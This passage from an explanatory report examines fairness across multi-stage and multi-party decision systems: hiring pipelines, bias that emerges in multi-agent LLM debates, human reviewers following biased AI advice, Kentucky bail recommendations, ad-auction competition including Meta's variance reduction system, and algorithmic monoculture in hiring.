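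Both stages can satisfy individual fairness. Similar people have similar chances of being hired, and similar people on the same team have similar chances of promotion. An auditor who checked one team at a time would find nothing wrong, because this is another case of testing a stage on the wrong pool. Comparing promotion rates across all the teams would reveal the problem.

When each stage judges people separately, individual unfairness grows only gradually as stages are added. Dwork and colleagues show that when stages consider people in cohorts, unfairness can reach its maximum after only two stages. Suppose a company divides all candidates into teams, hires one team at random, and promotes its members only if it is one particular team. Every candidate has the same chance of being hired, and the company always treats teammates identically. But if two identical candidates are on different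 teams, one may be certain of promotion if hired, while the other has no chance of it.

Even comparing people's average chances across the whole pipeline can miss differences in how they are treated. In another of their examples, two equally qualified candidates, Charlie and Danielle, are equally likely to get a job offer. Danielle's offer always comes with a 70% chance of promotion. Charlie's guarantees promotion 70% of the time and rules it out the other 30%. Their average prospects are equal, but only Charlie knows on receiving the offer whether a promotion will follow.

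A company that designed and tested the whole pipeline as one unit would have to redo the work whenever it changed its bonus scheme. A manager who sets pay may not know that software screened the applicants. Dwork and colleagues therefore make the first stage responsible for fairness. The company describes in advance the range of rules that later managers may use, then selects teams in a way that stays fair under any of them. In general, this means giving similar people similar chances both of being hired and of joining each relevant kind of team.

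The selection method depends on which rules might be applied later. Suppose those rules are based only on how many people of each ability level are on a team, such as a rule that promotes the best member. The company can then decide how many people to hire at each level, roughly in proportion to the candidates available, and use any individually fair method to choose within each level. It can still build balanced teams, but it cannot deliberately put the talented minority recruits on the same team, because talented minority and majority recruits must have similar chances of facing strong competition.

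Suppose instead that someone who replaced a similar team member would be treated almost the same way. The company can then give each candidate a chance of entering a draw, with similar chances for similar people. If enough people enter, the company picks the team from them at random. Otherwise, it starts again. Under mild conditions, similar people who are hired will have similar prospects afterwards.

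Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that, for some ranges of rules, no selection method works. Their guarantee also depends on managers choosing a rule without regard to who is on the team. If a company switches to equal bonuses because it dislikes the person about to receive the largest one, the guarantee no longer holds, even if equal bonuses were already an allowed rule.

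## Language models and human reviewers deciding together

When several models vote on an applicant, each one answers alone and a fixed rule combines the answers. In other systems, one component's conclusion depends partly on another's. Several language models may discuss an application until they agree, or a recruiter may read a program's recommendation before deciding. Testing each component alone can't measure this influence.

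### Three models in a debate

Developers make language models debate because the final answer is often more accurate than a single model's. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) studied whether debate also changes how evenly the models treat men and women. The study combined ten models released in 2024 and 2025 into groups of three. Twelve groups judged from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and eight judged whether a customer in the German credit data was a high credit risk.

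Each group debated in two formats. In the first, an open discussion, each model received the others' answers and reasons and suggested improvements. In the second, each model wrote a draft alone and then revised it after receiving the other drafts. A debate ended when all three models agreed, nearly always within five rounds. The table gives the difference between each system's accuracy for men and for women in three of the income groups.

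| Members | Gap of each member alone | Gap after open discussion | Gap after separate drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.099 |

The debate between GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Nemo had a wider gap than any of the three models. When GPT-4.1 debated two smaller models instead, the gap was narrower than that of any model in the debate. Madigan and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict a debate's bias from the bias of the models in it.

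They also compared every debate with each of its members. In the median comparison, the accuracy gap fell by 3% on the income data and 8% on the credit data. The gap in how often the models recognised people who really were high earners or high credit risks fell by 80% on both. Only the gap in precision grew, by 6% on the income data and 10% on the credit data. But in one comparison in 20, the accuracy gap grew by at least 38% on the income data or 45% on the credit data, and in the most extreme cases it more than doubled.

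Many of these differences could be noise, because the income task covered only 488 people. If about a third of them were women, as in the full dataset, each woman accounts for about 0.6 percentage points of the accuracy for women. Changing the answers for four women could therefore widen a gap from 0.115 to 0.136. The main results have no confidence intervals, so it is unclear whether the first debate in the table was less fair than its members or whether the difference arose by chance.

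The most alarming figure in the paper, a tenfold increase in bias, is measured from a very small starting point. Grok 4's precision differed between men and women by only 0.023 on its own, and the gap was 0.256 in its open discussion with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 alone had a gap of 0.277, so the discussion was slightly fairer than one of its members. The extremes also come from very few cases. On the income data, twelve groups of three members, each tested in two formats, give only 72 comparisons, so the worst 1% is less than one comparison.

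An accuracy gap is also a poor guide to which group is disadvantaged. In the full census dataset, about 30% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000. A program that always answered "no" would be right about 70% of the men and 89% of the women. Its gap of 0.19 would be larger than any in the table, even though it treated everyone the same. Using another measure can also change whether a debate appears more or less fair than its individual members. In the open discussion between GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Nemo, the gap in recognising high earners was only 0.003, compared with 0.069 to 0.151 for each model alone.

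Finally, the study instructed models working alone to answer without giving reasons, but required models in a debate to give them. Some of the change may come from the reasoning rather than the exchange between models. The study is a good argument for testing a debate as a whole, but much weaker evidence that debating makes decisions about people less fair.

### How a slight preference takes over

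If debates do sometimes amplify bias, conformity is a likely reason. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, borrows an equation that physicists use to describe how the atoms in a magnet come to point the same way. For a choice between two options, and leaving out random variation, it can be written as

m(next round) = tanh[(J × m(this round) + h) / T]

Here m is the balance of opinion, from −1 if every model chooses one option to +1 if every model chooses the other, and h is the models' own leaning. J is the total influence of the other answers, which grows with the number of answers each model receives and with its tendency to conform. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1.

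Suppose each model has a slight bias towards one option, with h = 0.1 and T = 1, so that 55% of the models choose it when they answer alone.

| Round | Share choosing the favoured option, weak pull (J = 0.5) | Share choosing it, strong pull (J = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 57% | 65% |
| 3 | 59% | 80% |
| 5 | 59% | 97% |

The threshold is J / T = 1. Below it, the exchange adds a little to the original leaning and then stops. Above it, each round's majority produces a larger majority in the next, until almost everyone agrees. The change is abrupt in a large population but more gradual in a debate among three to ten models.

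Okawa tested the theory on 11 models with two artificial tasks. In one, the models chose between two symbols, such as O and I. In the other, they assigned sets of duties to a female or a male name, for example by giving Jane a support role and John a management role. At low temperatures, even a weak leaning grew into near-unanimity within a few rounds, while higher temperatures suppressed the effect. Similarly, ten copies of a model picking shares came to favour US companies, and six copies judging pairs of answers came to favour those their own model had written.

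Most of these experiments measure bias between options, not between protected groups. A portfolio full of US shares, for example, may be a bad investment, but it doesn't discriminate against anyone. Only the task with names involves a protected characteristic, and even there the models sorted names rather than judging applicants. The theory also fits some models better than others. Okawa's estimate of the tendency to conform was highest for DeepSeek but negative for the GPT models. The negative estimates are hard to reconcile with the near-unanimity that one of those models, GPT-4.1 Nano, reached in the same research.

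The theory suggests several remedies, such as letting each model receive fewer of the others' answers or mixing different models. The final balance of opinion ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 with three copies of the same model, and from −0.5 to 0.2 with mixed groups. Each debate in the study by Madigan and colleagues combined three different models, which may help explain why the typical debate did little harm. Raising the temperature is less attractive when the decision concerns a person, because it leaves more of an applicant's result to chance.

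The number of models also affects the outcome. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied a game played by a group of copies of the same model. In each round, two copies drawn at random each choose one of two words, and they score points if their choices match. Each copy has a record of only its own recent rounds, yet the whole group nearly always settles on one word. For large groups, the researchers simulated the game from each model's recorded probabilities instead of running thousands of copies.

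Experiments showed that a group of copies of a model can strengthen the model's preference, create one where it had none, or reverse it. Llama 3.1 leaned towards "straight" over "gay" when it chose alone, but groups of six or more copies tended to settle on "gay". GPT-4o had no preference between "White" and "African" when it chose alone, but 63% of runs with the smallest groups reported ended with "African", and all runs with the largest groups did. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two copies to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

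A reversal can happen because a model with a record of earlier matches and mismatches chooses differently from a model with no record, which is the only case that a test of one copy covers. This experiment, too, measures a choice between words, so a group that settles on the word "African" has not favoured an African applicant. A modest lesson for employers is that a test with three copies of a model may not predict how 30 copies will behave.

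### What a reviewer can change

Employers usually rely on a person rather than a second model to catch a program's mistakes. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), researcher Kyra Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

Suppose a program would select a share a of some group, and a reviewer working alone would select a share r. If the reviewer follows the program in a share f of cases, whatever the merits of the case, the group's final selection rate is

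f × a + (1 − f) × r

This simple formula shows two different ways for review to fail.

| | Program alone | Reviewer alone | Share of cases in which the reviewer follows the program | Final selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copying:** group A | 60% | 45% | 80% | 57% |
| **Copying:** group B | 30% | 45% | 80% | 33% |
| **Uneven overrides:** group A | 60% | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| **Uneven overrides:** group B | 60% | 40% | 30% | 46% |

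In the copying example, the program is biased and the reviewer is not. Because the reviewer usually follows the program, the impact ratio rises only from 0.50 to 0.58. In the uneven-override example, the program and the reviewer would each select the two groups at equal rates if they worked alone. But the final impact ratio is 0.79 because the reviewer trusts the program's favourable assessments of group A more than its equally favourable assessments of group B.

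An employer worried that reviewers copy the model will want them to think for themselves, while one worried about uneven overrides may want to limit their discretion. Because these remedies conflict, an employer needs to know which problem it has.

### Reviewers who copied biased advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,526 résumé-screening decisions by 528 people in the United States. The decisions covered 16 jobs, half well paid and half poorly paid. For each decision, participants had four minutes to choose three of five men to interview. Four of the men had similarly good work histories, with names and club memberships that indicated their race. Two of these were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth man was plainly unqualified, and anyone who avoided him had to choose more men from one group than the other.

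Participants made their first decision without advice. They then received recommendations that were even, moderately biased or extremely biased. The researchers simulated this advice, basing the moderate bias on how real language models ranked résumés. These are the results for the well-paid jobs:

| Advice | Advice favouring white candidates | Estimated chance that a participant favoured white candidates |
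|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% |
| Even | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Extreme bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Extreme bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

By the formula above, people behaved as if they always followed the moderate advice and followed the extreme advice about four times in five. As Wilson put it, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were influenced by some of them.

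However, the experiment made copying easy. The candidates were so similar that participants could use the advice as a tie-breaker and lose nothing by following it. Each person received biased advice only twice, which is too few times to reveal a pattern, and most had little or no hiring experience. A recruiter who sees hundreds of recommendations for candidates of varying quality has more chance to notice a bias, although the experiment can't show how many would.

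The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 professionals who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) report it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had earlier done timed addition, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much borrowed money to return. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants, chose one from each pair, and earned more if a chosen applicant had worked or repaid well.

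About a third of the professionals had no advice. Another third had advice from a "generic" program that used sex and nationality as inputs and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest had advice from a program that was "fair" only in that it left out those two inputs. It still used income and education, which can act as proxies for them.

The researchers told participants which kind of program they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants followed both programs equally often. Without advice, they had favoured women. With the fair program that preference disappeared, and with the generic program they favoured men. The generic program also turned their choices against Italians, and the fair one did not remove the nationality bias.

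These professionals copied the programs' choices far less than the participants in the American study did. Even when a program clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than chance. One likely reason is that they could see real differences between the applicants in age, education, income and interview score, and had opinions about which differences mattered. Most of them would have earned more by always following the program.

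### Judges who overrode a risk score

In Kentucky, defendants with the same risk score got the same recommendation, but judges did not follow it equally. After an arrest, a judge decides whether a defendant must put up money to leave jail before trial. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that Kentucky scored defendants on 12 questions, such as whether they had a case pending or had missed court before. Judges learned whether the score meant low, moderate or high risk, but not the score.

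In June 2011, a new Kentucky law added a recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. In the months before, 90% of cases were in those two categories, but judges released only 32% of these defendants without money bail. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compares cases that received the new recommendation with high-risk cases that did not, before and after the change. Kentucky did not change how it calculated the risk scores, but lenient decisions rose by about 50% in the cases with a recommendation.

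The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had apparently been ignoring. After allowing for this, a revised version of the paper, Albright (2025), estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges, because if a released defendant committed a crime, some of the blame would fall on the legislature that had recommended the release.

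According to the 2024 version, Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who handled more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendation. The abstract and introduction of the 2025 version omit this finding, so it is less secure than the overall effect.

Such a gap can arise even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. Suppose 2,000 defendants in two counties all have low scores. At first, the judge in each county releases 40% of the defendants there without money bail. After the recommendation, the judge in North County releases 80%, while the judge in South County still releases 40%.

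| | White defendants | Released without money bail | Black defendants | Released without money bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North County | 800 | 640 | 200 | 160 |
| South County | 200 | 80 | 800 | 320 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **720 (72%)** | **1,000** | **480 (48%)** |

No group is worse off than before, and each judge has a perfect impact ratio of 1. But the two groups started with equal release rates, and Black defendants are now released at two-thirds the rate of white defendants. Training judges to treat defendants alike would not help, because both judges already do. To close the gap, the state would have to get South County's judge to respond to the recommendation.

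Individual judges may also have treated Black defendants differently. The Intercept (2020) reported that a 2019 study found Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate risk score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. Albright's presentation slides contain much the same statement. On its own, either statement could mean that individual judges were harsher to Black defendants or that harsher judges saw more of them.

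Judges often overrode the recommendations. The American Constitution Society (2018) calculated that the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed them. It rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, a rate that presumably includes people who paid bail. Megan Stevenson, a law professor who studied the reform, found that more than half of the initial improvement had disappeared by early 2016.

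### When review helped

In the European experiment, human review probably led to less discrimination than letting the generic program decide alone, because the professionals ignored so much of its advice. They ignored its good advice too, so the improvement came more from reducing the program's influence overall than from detecting discrimination. The experiment is usually cited as evidence against human oversight. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from it that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it, which is right if review is compared with a fair decision.

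The clearest improvement in that experiment was that the fair program removed the professionals' preference for women. Their other preferences influenced their choices as much with the program's advice as without it. A fair program can therefore make a reviewer fairer, but only on points where the reviewer is willing to follow its advice.

Wilson and colleagues tried to improve the reviewers themselves by having some of them first take an implicit association test. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and it resembles exercises used in workplace bias training. Participants who took it shifted their choices by about 13% towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and the shift did not show that people had become better at recognising biased advice.

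A reviewer is more likely to help when they know something relevant that the program does not. The professionals in the European study thought their strength was judging an applicant's particular circumstances. They also said that nobody told them when to override a program, and that they rarely learned whether their decisions had turned out well. Extra knowledge does not guarantee that a reviewer will help, since the doctors who reviewed the health program's recommendations could examine their patients but corrected very little of its racial bias.

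Gaudeul and colleagues recommend checking overrides for bias, though none of these experiments tested this check. An employer could start by counting, for each group, how often reviewers reject someone the program recommended and how often they accept someone it did not. In the earlier example of uneven overrides, the reviewer departed from the program in 10% of cases in group A and 70% in group B. The employer would easily see that difference in its records if it had kept both the program's original recommendations and the final decisions.

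## Many fair institutions deciding about the same person

An employer can check its reviewers' overrides because it holds all the records, but often no single organisation has them all. Whether someone hears about a job, gets a loan or finds work may depend on several companies that don't deal with one another. Each company can treat people fairly by its own standard while the combined effect of their decisions is unfair.

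### Two adverts competing for one space

Advertisers compete for the space on a web page each time someone opens it. Suppose an employer and a grocer both advertise online, and the grocer gets the space whenever both bid for it. If the grocer bids for a particular person with probability p and the employer with probability p′, that person sees the job advert with probability

(1 − p) × p′

The employer controls only p′. The rest depends on how much the grocer wants that person as a customer. Suppose Anna and Ben are equally qualified for the job, but Anna buys food for a large family while Ben mostly eats out.

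| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the grocer bids | 70% | 20% |
| Chance that the employer bids | 80% | 80% |
| **Chance of seeing the job advert** | **24%** | **64%** |

The employer treats Anna and Ben identically, as individual fairness requires for equally qualified people. The grocer treats them differently, which is fair if they differ at least that much as customers. Yet Ben is more than two and a half times as likely as Anna to see the job advert.

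Dwork and Ilvento prove in their Theorem 1 that this can happen with any two kinds of advert and any rule for choosing between two bids, provided that, for each advert, some people are neither exactly alike nor completely different. Tossing a coin whenever both advertisers bid would give Anna a 52% chance and Ben a 72% chance, narrowing the gap to 20 percentage points. Small differences in qualification can also lead to much larger differences in outcome. If the employer bid for Anna 70% of the time because she was slightly less qualified, the gap would be 43 percentage points instead of the permitted 10.

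The theorem establishes only that some pairs of fair advertisers produce an unfair result. If the grocer were equally keen on Anna and Ben, both would be equally likely to see the job advert. Unfairness arises when people who suit a job equally well are worth different amounts to another advertiser. Dwork and Ilvento expect this to be common, and they cite a field study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker of an advert for careers in science. The advert was meant to be neutral between men and women, but it reached them unevenly because other advertisers were competing hard for the attention of certain groups.

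### What Facebook changed

An advert can also reach groups unevenly because of the platform's own predictions. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain that Meta, which owns Facebook, gives each space to the advert with the highest total value:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose an employer bids $10 for a click, and Meta's software predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click. Leaving quality aside, the advert is worth 30 cents when the user is a man and 20 cents when the user is a woman. A rival advert worth 25 cents would therefore beat the employer's only when the user is a woman.

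Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and their co-authors developed a way to separate Meta's choices about who sees an advert from the advertisers' targeting. They ran pairs of adverts, compared who saw each one, and found that delivery was still skewed by sex and race.

In June 2022, Meta settled a federal complaint that its housing adverts discriminated. According to the Justice Department's summary, Meta stopped using one of its audience-selection tools for housing adverts and built a Variance Reduction System. Austin (2023) says in Meta's statement *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that the system started with US housing adverts in January 2023 and covered US job and credit adverts by October. Meta also stops advertisers in the United States, Canada and some European countries from targeting such adverts by age, sex or postcode.

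The system compares the people who have seen an advert with the people who could have seen it, then raises or lowers bids to make the two groups more similar. Variance is roughly the share of an advert's viewings that would have to move from one group to another to match the eligible audience. If the eligible audience's viewings are split equally between men and women but men account for only 40% of an advert's viewings, the variance is 10%. The settlement requires variance by sex to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of housing adverts with at least 1,000 viewings.

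Imana and colleagues found several weaknesses in this target. It counts viewings instead of people, so Meta could improve the figure by showing an advert repeatedly to the same women. It gives a small campaign as much weight as a large one. It also permits levelling down. If 60 men and 40 women would have seen an advert, Meta could meet the target by showing it to 40 of each, which wouldn't help any women.

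In tests that ran real adverts with and without Meta's system, the system reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. An alternative that split the advertiser's budget reached more people in every group at a lower cost, so the loss comes from Meta's design and isn't necessary for fairness.

A federal court was to oversee Meta's compliance until June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department. Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026) reports that equality bodies in the Netherlands and France ruled against Meta over job adverts in 2025. The campaign group Global Witness had placed adverts for real vacancies on Facebook with neutral wording and pictures. Meta showed the mechanics' jobs mainly to men and the teaching jobs mainly to women.

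### Reaching women but not mothers

Adjusting bids by sex can correct the overall figures for women and still leave some women out. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are equally qualified for a job, and 40 of the women are new mothers. A household goods company always outbids the employer for the new mothers and has no interest in anyone else.

| Share who see the job advert | Men | New mothers | Other women | All women |
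|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer bids equally for everyone | 50% | 0% | 50% | 30% |
| Employer bids more for women | 50% | 0% | 83% | 50% |

After the employer raises its bids for women, the advert satisfies demographic parity by sex. Variance as Meta measures it falls from 12.5% to zero. But all the extra viewings go to women who are not new mothers, because the employer still cannot outbid the other company for those who are. Fathers need not be affected. Dwork and Ilvento point out that the employer may have no data on who is a parent, and that the law may forbid it to collect any. Without that data, it can't check for this problem itself.

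They propose a repair called RandomizeThenClassify. Instead of letting the advertisers compete, the platform first picks one of them at random and then lets only that advertiser decide whether to bid. If it picks the employer and the grocer equally often, this is what happens to Anna and Ben:

| | Anna, competition | Ben, competition | Anna, repaired | Ben, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the job advert | 24% | 64% | 40% | 40% |
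| Sees the grocery advert | 70% | 20% | 35% | 10% |
| Sees neither | 6% | 16% | 25% | 50% |

The repair works for new mothers too. If the platform picks the employer half the time and the employer bids equally for everyone, 25% of men, 25% of new mothers and 25% of other women will see the job advert. Nobody has to know who is a mother. The advertisers do not have to coordinate or change their models, and a platform can run the procedure itself.

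The last row of the table shows that Anna and Ben between them now see about 30% fewer adverts, and a platform earns nothing from an empty space. If the platform offered the space to the second advertiser whenever the first declined, the competition would return. Anna's chance of seeing the job advert would be 52% and Ben's 72%, exactly as with the coin toss. Dwork and Ilvento also describe a repair that adjusts the losing advertiser's bids, but it requires the advertisers to coordinate.

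### At least one loan or job

Lenders do not usually compete for applicants in a way that stops a second lender from considering them. A person whom one lender refuses can try another, and most people need only one mortgage. Dwork and Ilvento therefore define OR fairness, which requires that similar people have similar chances of at least one acceptance. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one acceptance from two lenders is

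1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

This is the reverse of the employer example, where applicants had to pass both tests. The medium and mixed groups from that example now get different results.

| | Chance at one lender | Chance at one or both of two lenders |
|---|---|---|
| Medium group, everyone | 75% | 93.75% |
| Mixed group, strong half | 100% | 100% |
| Mixed group, weak half | 50% | 75% |
| **Mixed group, average** | **75%** | **87.5%** |

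Each lender approves the two groups at the same rate, but a member of the medium group is more likely to get a loan from at least one lender. Applying to a second lender can help anyone in the medium group, but it doesn't help strong applicants, who already have a loan.

Dwork and Ilvento suggest that this violation may be only a technicality. Any two people whose chances differed now have chances that are closer together. The gap between a weak and a medium applicant has fallen from 25 percentage points to about 19, and the gap between a medium and a strong one from 25 to about 6. A lender could restore parity by treating everyone in the mixed group as average, but it would have to ignore accurate information about them.

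That is a fair defence of how the lenders treat individuals. The group figures still matter to a regulator who cares about people with no access to credit, because 12.5% of the mixed group gets no loan, twice the share in the medium group. The impact ratio of 0.93 would barely show this difference.

Individuals can also move further apart. If two lenders each give one applicant a chance a and another a higher chance b, the gap in their chances of at least one loan is

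(b − a)(2 − a − b)

When two institutions decide independently, the gap between two people's chances of at least one success is wider than the gap at each institution if their chances at each one add up to less than 100%. Suppose two people apply for competitive jobs, and every employer independently gives one of them a 10% chance of an offer and the other a 20% chance. After five applications, their chances of at least one offer are 41% and 67%, so the gap has grown from 10 points to 26. After 20 applications, the gap is down to about 11 points, and it keeps shrinking with further applications.

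Suppose a set of institutions satisfies OR fairness and gives everybody at least an even chance of at least one acceptance. Dwork and Ilvento prove that adding another institution preserves OR fairness if the new one is fair by the same measure of similarity and also gives everybody at least an even chance. Many lenders might meet these conditions, but employers with hundreds of applicants for each job will not.

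Some people also apply for more jobs than others. If every employer gives everyone a 30% chance, someone who has time for two applications has a 51% chance of an offer, and someone who makes five has an 83% chance.

These calculations assume that each institution decides independently. If the two lenders in the table used the same model, and it always gave the same applicant the same verdict, a second application would never change the result. Applicants in both groups would have a 75% chance of a loan however many of these lenders they tried. The groups would be equal again, but a quarter of each would have no loan.

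### Employers that share a vendor

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, recall the case of Kyle Behm, which the writer Cathy O'Neil publicized. Behm applied for one job after another, was rejected each time, and eventually learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected a mental health condition and marked him down for it. If only one firm had used that algorithm, it would have affected only one of his applications.

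Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The comparison is with farming, where one disease can ruin a whole region that grows a single crop. Employers often buy hiring software from the same few vendors, such as HireVue or Workday, the defendant in *Mobley v. Workday*. By May 2023, over 60% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest US companies, used HireVue's algorithms.

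That figure comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the first study to follow real applicants across many employers that used one vendor. The vendor, pymetrics, asked applicants to play online games that measure traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. For each job, it trained a model to distinguish the employer's current staff from other people in its database. The data cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applicants, whom employers would probably reject without further review.

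Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If the four decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate, only about 3% would have got none. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, which was also more than chance would predict.

Some of this happened because 42 models served more than one employer, but the more common reason was probably that different models used the same game results. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so one poor performance could hurt their applications to several employers for most of a year.

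Bommasani and colleagues also asked what would have happened if people had applied more widely. They had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models. Every applicant got at least one recommendation, and the least successful got 52. But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also limited the simulation to jobs that shared applicants with those the person had actually applied for. In that simulation, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of universal rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

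It is harder to say how much of this is the vendor's fault. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants whom every company ignored was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. But the economists had designed their applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and two excellent recruiters would often reject the same weak candidate without consulting each other. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate measure of applicants' quality, so their result mixes repeated mistakes with repeated correct judgements.

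Their findings about race do not depend on such a measure. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. When the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and these positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and 15%. Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model before using it. Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, so the true number of affected applicants is probably higher.

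### When is it wrong to be refused everywhere?

The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that an arbitrary rejection by one firm is usually no great wrong, because the next firm may decide differently. They think it becomes a serious wrong when the same algorithm shuts a person out of a whole range of opportunities, even if the people it excludes share no trait such as race or sex. Hedden and Raghavan place two later papers, by Bommasani and others in 2022 and by Connor Toups and others in 2023, in the same line of argument. Creel has since added that people whom a system excludes everywhere can reasonably object to it if an alternative with few drawbacks would reduce such exclusion rather than shift it to someone else. Creel's preferred alternative is for each firm to add some randomness to its screening.

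Hedden and Raghavan reply that employers with 90 vacancies and 100 applicants will leave ten people without a job whether they use one algorithm or 90. If every employer ranks people in the same order, the runner-up at one firm is the first choice at the next. With separate algorithms, someone can come second on every list and get no job. A shared algorithm therefore changes which people are left out, but it may not change the number.

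This reply is persuasive about jobs, provided that employers fill their vacancies. They may not if they all pursue the same few candidates. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) models this problem with employers who take account of one another when choosing whom to interview. The reply is weaker for loans, because a lender can often approve everyone above a cut-off, so the number of loans is not fixed like the number of vacancies. Hedden and Raghavan agree that, with fixed cut-offs, separate algorithms would accept more people than a shared one.

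It is also unclear whether sharing an algorithm makes it more likely that a whole group, such as a racial group, will miss out. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, choosing one guarantees that a group is excluded entirely. If no algorithm is that biased, choosing one guarantees that no group is excluded entirely, whereas using several could still exclude a group entirely by chance.

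Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that employers can do worse by adopting a shared model even when it is more accurate than the ones it replaces. In a simple version of their argument, two firms each hire one of three candidates, one of whom is outstanding. Each firm has its own model, which ranks that candidate first half the time and last otherwise. A shared model would raise the first-place share to 70% and still rank the candidate last the rest of the time. The firms choose in random order. The table gives one firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

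| | Rival uses its own model | Rival uses the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own model | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Firm uses the shared model | 52.5% | 35% |

The firm is better off with the shared model, whatever its rival does. But if both firms adopt it instead of keeping their own models, the chance that both overlook the outstanding candidate rises from 25% to 30%, because the second firm repeats the first firm's mistake when the shared model is wrong.

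Hedden and Raghavan, one of whom wrote the earlier paper, think the damage is usually modest. Even separate models make many of the same mistakes, because developers train them on similar data. A firm can also gain an advantage by finding good people its rivals overlook. In their simulation, a model that averaged every firm's estimate of each candidate chose better candidates than separate models did, and separate models chose better ones than an ordinary shared model. They admit that firms may find it impractical to pool their estimates.

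Hedden and Raghavan take another objection more seriously, that a shared system may stop learning about people it has misjudged. If the first few recruiters on a hiring platform ignore someone's profile, the platform may stop showing it, and the mistake may never be found. Separate systems would give the person several chances to make a first impression. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, separate systems were better at identifying the better of two options. They also cite research on a large company's hiring data, which tested an algorithm that gave extra credit to candidates whose quality was harder to predict. It selected a more diverse group because the uncertainty was greater for minority candidates.

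Hedden and Raghavan argue that one advantage of a shared model is that discrimination is easier to find and correct when one algorithm decides than when the result depends on dozens. The pymetrics study supports the claim that it is easier to find, since researchers could run the same people through 495 models only because one company held all the models. But pymetrics gave them access voluntarily, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from giving researchers access.

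## Measuring and repairing fairness in the whole system

An end-to-end audit compares final outcomes across groups for everyone who entered the system. It takes more work than testing a single model, because someone has to collect records from every component and match them person by person.

Suppose a lender runs three checks on every applicant and lends only to people who pass all three. A vendor's software verifies the applicant's identity, the lender's own model predicts whether the applicant will repay, and an employee decides whether the applicant can afford the loan.

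### Auditing the lender from end to end

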